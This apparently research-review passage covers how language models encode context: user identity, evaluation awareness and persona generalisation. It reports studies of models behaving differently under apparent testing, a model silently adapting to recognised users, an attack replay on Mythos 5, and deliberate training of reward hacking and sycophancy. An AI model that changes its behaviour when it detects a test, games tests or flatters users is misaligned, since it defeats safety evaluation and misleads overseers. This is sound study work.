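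Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that models' answers differed with the way users wrote. They took 8,011 real chatbot conversations with people whose demographic details were known, and added a new question to the end of each. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer never depended on the user's identity. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered each question with yes, no or a salary.

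Both models' answers varied with the user's group. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on a little under half of the medical questions, and was more likely to advise Black users to seek care. Both models recommended lower salaries for non-white users than for white ones. These results are well above chance, which would produce a difference on about 5% of questions by the study's criterion. But the medical and legal questions were the ones each model was least certain about, where a small influence has the most effect on the answer. Averaged over all the questions in an area, gender and ethnicity shifted the log odds by about 0.1 or less. A shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%.

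The cause of the shifts is also uncertain. Kearney and colleagues attribute them to the way people write. But people in different groups may also have discussed different subjects, and some may have mentioned their age or religion outright. The models could have responded to any of this without inferring who the user was. Rewriting the same conversations in another group's typical language would help isolate the effect of wording, as would changing the model's internal representation of its user.

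A model can adapt to a particular person when it is told their name. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 with 280 user identities, each given by an email address and a short note on the person's work. With well-known people in AI, the model was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. Celebrities from other fields had almost no effect, so fame alone does not explain the drop. In the runs the researchers inspected, the model's reasoning mentioned the user in fewer than 1% of trials.

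The model silently adapted to a person it recognised, but it could do so from the name, without recognising anyone's prose. To connect this with Piper's test, researchers could remove the name and send two versions of the same request, one written by a well-known person and one by a stranger.

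## Whether the context encoded in a model controls its output

The genre probes in Mistral-7B and the camera-pose probes in *AC3D* could read a context from a model's activations, but a model need not use everything that a probe can read. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, g and s. The number g is 1 for police reports and 0 for novels, while s describes the last few words. The model scores "officers" as a possible next word with a weighted sum:

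score = w₁ · g + w₂ · s

A probe that reads g identifies every police report, whatever the weights are. But if w₁ is 0, changing g doesn't change the score, even though the activations still encode the genre. A probe can also succeed by reading a feature that only correlates with the context, such as the time format in police reports.

### Three ways to test for use

In the toy example, steering would add α to g, which raises the score by α · w₁, so the output changes only if the model uses g. In a real network, a large α can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. An effect therefore shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that it normally does. Any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same length.

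Removing a direction tests more directly whether the output depends on information that is already there. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

This sets the part of h along v to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output then stops varying with the context, the model was probably using that part. If the output still varies, the model may hold the same information in another direction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, then found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Because they trained the behaviour in, the experiment shows that the method can work, but not that other models have such a direction.

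Researchers can also change one cue in the prompt, such as a sentence describing a request as hypothetical, without editing the activations directly. This tests the model under ordinary conditions but doesn't show which activations produce any change in the output.

### Tests and real use

The context researchers have studied most closely in this way is whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results are a poor guide if models behave differently outside tests. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". Possible cues include lettered answer options, neatly worded problems and staged moral dilemmas.

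In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models and probed 35 of them. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation for real-use prompts from the average for test prompts. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activation lay along the resulting direction.

Their measure of success, AUROC, compares the scores of the two groups:

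AUROC = P(a random test prompt scores higher than a random real-use prompt)

Suppose three test prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real-use prompts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The test prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one test prompt and one real-use prompt, so the AUROC is 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold researchers choose to separate the two classes.

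The best probe reached 0.86, at the sixth of 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Half of the models had their best layer in the first 46% of the network. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same method on 11 models and obtained 0.87 for Llama 3.2 1B at the same depth.

The layer where probes worked best varied greatly between models. In Qwen 2.5, it was about 96% of the way through the network for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2 to 3% of the way through for those with 14 and 32 billion. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers. However, the first few layers have combined little information from different parts of the prompt, so a probe that works best there may only be detecting particular words.

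### Steering one layer or several

Nayan and colleagues then steered the models along the direction that separates tests from real use. In Gemma2-9B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, steering a single layer changed the AUROC for telling tests from real use by at most 0.017.

Steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once had much larger effects. The AUROC for classifying chat transcripts fell by up to 0.123. On another set of questions, the steered model labelled every real-use prompt an evaluation. The share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points (15 requests). Random directions had none of these effects, so the direction can affect the model's output. But the single-layer and multi-layer experiments used different models, so the number of layers may not be the only reason for the difference.

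Steering the model towards "test" made it give more harmful answers, and steering it towards "real use" made it give fewer. If the direction simply meant that someone was checking the answers, the opposite result would be more natural.

### Changing how a prompt frames a request

The same study gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt included a statement that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it included a statement that the situation was real. Compliance with harmless prompts barely changed. Both statements reduced compliance with harmful requests, whereas steering towards "test" and towards "real use" had opposite effects.

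The direction may also encode the idea that nothing in the prompt is real. Calling a request hypothetical increased compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. But compliance changed significantly in only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing, so many models showed no clear reaction to these cues.

Nayan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as real or hypothetical. The model firmly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Full compliance hardly changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%, because most of the drop in refusals became ambiguous answers. The framing therefore affected the responses, but calling this a 6-point loss of safety would overstate the effect.

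Across the models, the strength of the probe signal was unrelated to how well the models' own answers identified tests (a rank correlation of −0.11). Models that identified tests better were also more resistant to the framings of harmful requests (−0.79), even after the researchers controlled for model size. This correlation doesn't establish that recognising a test causes the resistance.

### Before and after fine-tuning

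In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau examined how the distinction develops during training and reported results for six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task but addressed it to different people, such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". They tested it on real chatbot conversations and on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7.

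For two of the models, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, the developers had published versions from earlier in training. The base models already separated tests from real use. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, sharpened the separation, and later training changed it little. The directions from all versions after the base model were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 for Olmo3-7B and 0.83 for Olmo3-32B.

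Predicting ordinary training text is therefore enough to produce some form of this distinction, which makes sense because exam questions and casual requests continue differently. Fine-tuning seems to have adjusted an existing direction rather than created the distinction.

#### How often models mention a test

A model can separate tests from real use internally but rarely mention the difference. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 grade them for signs that the model had recognised a test. In the table, a clear sign is an explicit statement or a deliberate change of strategy.

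| Model | Any sign, including weak hints | Clear sign |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.10% |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.20% |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 0.07% |

The highest rate of clear signs was six responses in 3,000. Fine-tuning raised the overall rate from 0.5% to 3.7% in Olmo3-7B and from 0.9% to 3.4% in Olmo3-32B, but the increase consisted of weak hints, and clear signs were no more common than in the base models.

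The rates depend on the model, the prompts and the grader. In this study, the grader had instructions to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the output of the reasoning model QwQ-32B mentioned being tested in 17.8% of cases. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because its output stated too often that it was being tested.

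The probes in the August study barely predicted which responses would contain a sign. The rank correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, partly because signs were so rare. If one response in 20 contained a sign, even a probe that ranked all of those responses first would reach only about 0.38. But random directions did at least as well as the probe in four of the six models, so there is little evidence that probe scores and signs are linked.

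Steering a single layer towards "test" nevertheless raised the average grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. At the strongest setting, the added vector was as long as an average activation, which is a very large change, and Qwen3-32B often returned nothing. Some of the prompts used to find the direction also named an evaluator, so adding that direction may make words about evaluation more likely without changing how the model handles the request.

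A model's statements about its situation can also differ from its behaviour. In a simulated replay for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Mythos 5 that its target was a real, uninvolved person. This did not lower the model's attack rate, although the model more often acknowledged the harm when asked.

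### Do the probes detect only the format of a test?

Many studies train a probe on exam questions and casual chat, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova separated layout from purpose by rewriting real user requests as test questions, for example with four lettered options. Devbunova also used opening lines from a dialogue test, which look like ordinary conversation. The table shows the share of each group that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

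| Prompts | Layout | Probe trained on exam questions and casual chat | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Free-form | 0% | 100% |
| Real user requests | Free-form | 0% | 0% |
| Real user requests rewritten as test questions | Test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the layout of tests. When the user requests were rewritten in an academic tone but without that layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

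The second probe seems to show that the activations also contain information about a prompt's purpose, but it could have learned to recognise the prompts' sources instead. All the free-form test prompts came from a single dataset, and another language model had written all the requests in test format. Also, an opening line of dialogue hardly counts as a test without the question that normally follows it. A stronger check would use prompts from new sources.

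The models' own answers were prone to the same confusion. Nayan and colleagues had 32 models classify prompts from Devbunova's four groups, and the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts.

In another experiment, the probes still performed well after changes in wording that made the models less accurate. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on questions about whether a model was under test, then rewrote other questions from the same set. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at answering the questions fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. These probes scored above the earlier maximum of 0.86 because they were trained on the same kind of question. The result rules out dependence on the exact wording, but the rewrites kept each question's subject, so the probe may have relied on topic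 or another surface cue.

### Reading and changing a chatbot's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, combined probing and steering for another kind of context, the user's identity. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B.

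The researchers trained two kinds of probe. They trained reading probes on the activations at the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", which they appended to the conversation. They trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, where the chatbot was about to answer.

To test the effect on the output, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered ten of the model's layers towards one type of user and then towards the opposite type. They then had GPT-4 match the two answers to the two types, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

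| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading probe, answers matched after steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probe, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Control probe, answers matched after steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were more accurate, but the control probes were better for steering. The best direction for reading a context is therefore not necessarily the best for changing the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes worked better because they came from activations the chatbot was using for many different requests.

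Some of the changes affected facts as well as tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first mentioned both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the chatbot's estimates and let users change them. They argued that the probes were doing more than reading the conversation's words, since accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with a classifier that had access only to short sequences of characters or words in the text. Its accuracy is the floor that a probe has to beat:

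share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible score given the whole input. In one example, a text classifier trained on true and false statements about numbers scored 0.49 on statements about translations, while probes on a language model scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the probes recovered 0.48 / 0.51, or 94%, of the headroom between the classifier's score and the ceiling.

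For user attributes, the text classifier scored 92 to 98%, which left the probes almost no room to do better. Every reading probe scored within the classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored slightly below the classifier. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither prove nor disprove that the model has an internal picture of the user, because the role-played users had instructions to reveal their attributes. When the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90%. Testing the probes the same way would leave them more room to outperform the classifier.

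Garg's criticism applies to the probes' accuracy, not to the steering results. The directions did change the chatbot's answers, but the steering was strong and the researchers had chosen questions whose answers might depend on the user. In Kearney and colleagues' study of real conversations, which used other models, gender and ethnicity shifted the answers only slightly on average.

### Do activations contain more than the answers reveal?

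When a probe identifies a context correctly but the model's answer is wrong, the model may have encoded information that it didn't use, or it may have failed to follow the instructions. Manek compared probes with direct answers on the same 400 questions about tests and real use. For Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, but only 51% of the model's answers were correct. 40% of its answers were unusable, so poor instruction following may explain the gap. Gemma 2 2B answered 77% of the questions correctly, although its probe had a lower AUROC of 0.76.

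A similar question arises about whether an answer is true. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction from wrong answers to right ones. When they used it to choose answers on a science exam, they got 66.5% right with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4% when they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The October 2026 version has a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The main exception to that "mostly not" is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

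The comparison depends heavily on how researchers measure the model's output. The probability of an answer reflects its wording as well as its truth, so it can underestimate how accurate the model would be if prompted to choose between answers. The exception for TruthfulQA is plausible for the same reason. People often repeat misconceptions, which makes them likely text even if the model's activations separate them from the truth.

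Other recent studies also found little or no gap in most settings. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer often do as well as a probe on the activations. It did find a gap in one task, where a model had to judge the final position of an ant after a few moves on a grid. A probe scored 0.70 and the model's own answers scored 0.59, with chance at 0.5. On paths too long for the model to follow, both were close to chance.

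These findings may not carry over to context. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model can produce text without representing whether it is correct. Genre and purpose affect which words come next, so training is more likely to make a model represent them. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted what kinds of capability a request called for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the property. In this case, the activations held information about the request that word counts did not capture.

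## Whether models store separate contexts or combine shared features

A first-person crime novel shares its genre with other crime novels and its use of "I" with diaries. A model could represent this context as one item in a long list, or as a combination of "crime" and "first person", features it also uses for other texts. The difference affects how well the model handles combinations it has rarely seen, and whether a behaviour that developers train in one context spreads to others where they don't want it.

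### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses about how models represent context make different predictions. If a model stores contexts separately, each context has its own representation, and the model learns about it only from that context's examples. If a model combines shared features, it represents a context by properties such as genre, narrative person and author, and reuses each property in many contexts. If a model has a default persona, one character, usually the helpful assistant, influences the output in every context, and particular contexts add local variations.

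| | Unfamiliar combination, such as a recipe by a hard-boiled detective | New behaviour trained in one context |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | The model falls back on the closest context it knows | The behaviour stays in that context |
| Shared features | The model combines what it knows about recipes and detectives | The behaviour spreads to contexts with the same features |
| Default persona | The model writes the assistant's recipe with some detective style | The behaviour spreads widely if the context is close to the default, and otherwise stays local |

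A model could also mix these methods, for example by storing Jane Austen's novels separately and describing forum posts by shared features.

### Counting the dimensions

Suppose a model distinguishes eight genres, three narrative persons and 50 authors. That makes

8 × 3 × 50 = 1,200 combinations

A full belief gives each combination a probability and needs 1,199 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. Separate beliefs about genre, person and author need only

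7 + 2 + 49 = 58 dimensions

The small transformers that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained on five hidden processes saved space in this way.

A residual stream of several thousand numbers could hold 1,199 dimensions, so this example doesn't rule out storing each combination separately. But a million authors would give 24 million combinations, and even tracking the author separately from the other attributes would take about a million dimensions. Leading models can recognise many individual writers, so they presumably either describe writers by shared features too, such as subject and vocabulary, or represent only the few most likely candidates for each text.

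Separate beliefs lose information when the features depend on each other. Suppose a prompt comes from either a first-person memoir or a third-person news report, with equal probability. Separate beliefs record only that each genre and each person has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying them gives every combination a probability of 0.25, so half of the total goes to third-person memoirs and first-person news reports, which the full belief excludes. The information lost is

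loss = Σ P(genre, person) · log [P(genre, person) / (P(genre) · P(person))]

which is one bit here, and zero if the features are independent. If the next word is "I", the full belief switches to the memoir at once. The separate belief about genre stays at 0.5 unless the model also treats "I" as direct evidence of genre.

Authors and genres depend on each other even more, since most authors write in only a few genres. A model could keep only the strongest dependencies. A joint belief about genre and person, plus a separate belief about the author, needs 23 + 49 = 72 dimensions and would solve the memoir problem.

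### Known tasks and general rules

Training on more varied data can move a model from recalling known cases to using a general rule. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, demonstrated this with small transformers and numerical tasks. Each task had a hidden list w of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight numbers x and a result

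y = w · x + noise

and the model had to predict each result from the earlier examples. The researchers varied the number of different weight lists in training, up to about a million.

They compared the models with two ideal predictors. One averages the lists of eight weights from the training tasks, counting each list in proportion to exp(−squared error on the examples / 2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. The other, ridge regression, estimates the eight weights directly from the examples and can produce any list. The first predictor resembles storing contexts separately, and the second resembles combining eight shared features. This is only an analogy, because the comparison used the models' outputs and didn't examine how they stored the tasks.

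With up to about 64 training tasks, the models matched the recall predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also tested new tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. On these, models trained on 32 tasks did as badly as recall, those trained on 1,024 did better than recall but worse than ridge regression, and those trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression. The models trained on 32,768 tasks had a higher loss on their training tasks than recall would have had.

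More examples of the same tasks moved the models towards recall when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards the general rule when it was above. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of weights doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

#### What happens with an unfamiliar source

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two kinds of behaviour in three settings. One setting is a version of drawing balls from an urn. In a simplified example, a model has learned from two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and now sees draws from a new urn with 60%. The table gives the predicted probability that the next ball is red.

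| Draws so far | Recall of the two known urns | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 red out of 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 red out of 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With more draws, the recall predictor assigns a higher probability to the wrong urn. Similarly, a model that only recalled known genres would treat an unfamiliar genre as the closest familiar one, and a longer prompt would not help. The transformers that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts failed on new concepts, as expected under this account when the training data has so little diversity.

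Wurgaft and colleagues describe a trained model's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complicated it is:

log odds of recall over the general rule = γ · N^(1−α) · (loss advantage of recall) − (extra complexity of recall)

N is the amount of training, and α and γ are fitted constants. A third constant sets how heavily complexity counts. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Recall needs a list of every known task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

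According to this formula, the simpler general rule dominates early in training. Recall has a lower loss on the training tasks, and this advantage builds up until it can outweigh recall's extra complexity. The formula closely matched the models' predictions across 72 sets of conditions, with an average R² of 0.97 for the regression tasks. Networks with wider feed-forward layers relied more on recall, which the formula captured as a smaller penalty for complexity.

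The two studies disagree about what happens when training data is very varied. Raventós and colleagues found that models above the threshold kept moving towards the general rule, even after two million training steps. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift back towards recall even with many urns. They predict that the time before recall takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and that recall may never take over if the two predictors give nearly the same answers. The earlier study could have missed a drift that was slow enough, but the two studies also used different tasks.

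Web text comes from a vast number of contexts, which should favour general rules. But some contexts are so common that storing them separately would greatly reduce the loss. A large model might therefore recall a famous author's style and work out an unknown blogger's style from more general features. Nobody has tested this directly, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

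### Labelling the source of training text

Researchers can label training text with part of its context and then recombine the labels. For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter language model on passages that each began with a code for their source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. Given the Horror code and the words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. Given the Reviews code and the same words, it praised a tool that "does the job well" and gave it a rating of four.

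Some of the training text came with web addresses, and the model could also use invented ones. Given a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, it wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007 (though Blair had left office by the exact date in the address), Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Given an address about a "star", it wrote about astronomy if the site was CNN's and about an actress if it was an entertainment site. The model had never seen these exact addresses, so it must have combined information about the site, the date and the subject.

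Given the code for a politics forum and a prompt in French, CTRL wrote a French forum post about US immigration policy. Keskar and colleagues found no such combination in the training data, which suggests that the model combines shared features rather than storing each context separately. However, they published only a few examples and gave no success rate.

The same model can also infer a text's probable source using Bayes' rule. Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior, because using the real proportions put too much weight on the largest ones. The model attributed the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet to Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. Even a full stop could change the result. The model attributed "Global warming is a lie" most strongly to a forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a full stop, and to a forum for simple explanations when it didn't.

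#### When labels help and when they harm

Gao and colleagues found that training efficiency improved even when the addresses were scrambled, so that they grouped documents by site but contained no meaningful words. They concluded that the labels mainly show which documents belong together. This is compatible with separate storage, since a model could learn each scrambled label on its own. But an invented address such as www.factquizmaster.com can help only if the model also uses the parts of an address.

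A model can become dependent on labels. Gao and colleagues trained a model only on text labelled with its web address. When they then left out the addresses, the model scored 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without them. Leaving addresses out of the last tenth of training prevents this drop, and the model still responds to them. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, such a model's output was several times less toxic than that of a standard model given no address.

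In Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars, training with three or five labels hurt performance mainly on the shortest unlabelled prompts, even though half of the training strings had been unlabelled. Labels seem to give a model less practice at inferring the context from few cues, which matters less when the prompt contains many.

Gao and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt in most of their tests, so the tests might not reveal a weakness with short prompts. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Higuchi and colleagues.

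A full belief about the 32 grammars needs 31 dimensions, but the grammars come from five two-way choices, so separate beliefs about each choice need only five. Higuchi and colleagues could read information about the grammar with probes, but this doesn't show which of the two forms the models used.

A model can also learn what a name means from a description instead of labelled examples. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, without examples of their replies. The model called itself Pangolin, the chatbot that always answers in German, more often after seeing German replies to English questions. It could not reliably name the other two, one that gave wrong yes/no answers and one that preferred words starting with vowels. Answering in German is probably a much more familiar feature than either of these.

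### Why it helps to learn from several sources together

Sharing features has a statistical advantage as well as saving space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, compared one model trained on K labelled sources with K models trained on one source each. In their theory, some parameters describe what all the sources have in common and others describe a single source. The joint model can estimate the common parameters from all the data, while each separate model has to estimate them from its own share. The ratio of the upper bounds on the error is

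joint bound / separate bound = √(1 − β · (K − 1) / K)

where β measures the similarity of the sources, from 0 to 1. With ten sources and β = 0.5, the ratio is 0.74. If the sources have nothing in common it is 1, and if they are identical it falls to 0.32.

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of three or ten types of object, with 500 or 1,000 pictures of each. Training on all the types together improved a standard measure of image quality by 1 to 10% over training on each type separately, across all eight comparisons. The improvement was always larger when the types were more similar. It was also larger with ten types than with three in three of four comparisons, but fell from 5.2 to 3.8% in the fourth.

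The theory assumes that each item has a label and that the network already separates shared parameters from source-specific ones. It therefore explains why sharing would be useful, but does not show whether a language model trained on unlabelled text learns the right features to share.

### Truthfulness as a shared feature

In an early attempt to find such a feature, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group together sources that are usually right, such as reputable newspapers, because their texts share other properties, such as a formal style. The group forms a "truthful persona", which a model can infer from a question and use to answer it, even if it has seen the question answered wrongly many times.

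When Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, was given questions that invite common misconceptions, a linear probe on its activations for the question alone could partly predict whether its answer would be true, with an F1 of about 0.65. After further training on true answers to some of the questions, the model answered 74% of the other questions truthfully, up from 39%. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure from 39% to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

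The questions in the two sets concerned unrelated facts, such as blood types and the climate. If models stored each topic separately, we would not expect such a change. But Joshi and colleagues mention a simpler explanation, which is that many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a second collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

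A second experiment used invented arithmetic, in which every operator had a true and a false meaning and each equation began with its author's name. In the first version, some authors were usually right about all the operators and others were usually wrong. In the second, each author was right about a different set of operators. The model then predicted how a new author would use an operator that this author had never used in training. In the first version, where truthful authors formed a group, it predicted that a truthful author would stay truthful. In the second, it copied the author with the most similar record, even when this produced the wrong answer.

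Just before the arithmetic model answered, probes could read both the true and the false result from its activations, whichever kind of author the equation named. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model calculates both results and that the persona determines which one it writes. In that case, a change to how the model selects an answer could affect every topic at once. However, the arithmetic model received each author's name, while a language model usually has to infer the author from the text.

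### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Behaviour that developers reward in one context can appear in others. For example, an OpenAI chatbot rewarded for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and tries to predict when such behaviour will spread.

One proposal is that the default persona, the helpful assistant, is partly active in every context. Training in a context close to the default would change this shared persona and therefore affect the model's behavior in other contexts. Training in a more distant context would change only the persona specific to that context.

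To test this, Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. Their 15 training prompts included "You are a helpful assistant" and descriptions of a secretary, an angel and an amnesiac. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). Training each model separately on every combination of prompt and behaviour produced 120 trained models.

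For each model, they measured

narrowness = rate of the behaviour with the training prefix − average rate with other prefixes

A value near zero means that the behaviour spread everywhere. For brief reasoning, they used the relative difference in length instead.

Each prefix also had a persona vector, the average of the original model's activations at the last input token over 10,000 web texts. The distance between two vectors was 1 minus their cosine similarity, averaged over the middle layers. Behaviour trained with a prefix tended to be narrower the farther the prefix's vector was from the default's, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers measured the distances before training, so the distances can predict, though imperfectly, how far a behaviour will spread.

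Zhao and colleagues then replaced the trained model's activations with the original model's at certain tokens. Replacing them at the prefix tended to remove more of a narrow behaviour, while replacing them at the marker that opens the assistant's reply had more effect on a broad one. That marker is the same in every context, so it is a plausible place for a shared persona to act.

#### Changing how far behaviour spreads

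If closeness to the default causes behaviour to spread, moving a prefix closer to the default should make later training spread more. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it again on the same behaviour with one of three other prefixes. Average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. The first stage explains part of this drop, because it had already made goblins common across prefixes. But the second stage raised the rate with other prefixes from about 46% to 68%, while the same training without the first stage had left that rate at 0.4%. The goblin training also reduced narrowness for a different behaviour, agreeing with wrong answers, from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

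A more direct experiment used a prefix describing a "playful" mentor. The researchers first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts the same way with this prefix as with no prefix, and then taught it the target behaviours. For comparison, they trained the mentor's answers to match an amnesiac's, or two other personas' answers to match each other.

| First stage of training | Mentor's distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, agreeing with wrong answers | Narrowness, reward hacking |
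|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Another persona matched to amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default had the largest effect on all three behaviours, as the hypothesis predicts, but distance can't be the whole explanation. Matching removed 94% of the distance, but goblins remained largely confined to the mentor prefix. Training an unrelated persona barely changed the mentor's distance from the default, yet it reduced narrowness for agreeing with wrong answers by 9 points.

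#### Keeping behaviour in its context

Zhao and colleagues also tried to stop behaviour from spreading, by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers without a system prompt:

total loss = loss on the new behaviour + change in the answers given by default

The researchers applied the penalty while training Qwen to mention goblins when a prefix described it as "a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, the model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers with that prefix and 39% with other prefixes. With the penalty, it did so in 61% and 4.5%. The penalty did not include the other prefixes, so protecting the default answers also protected contexts that the researchers had not specified.

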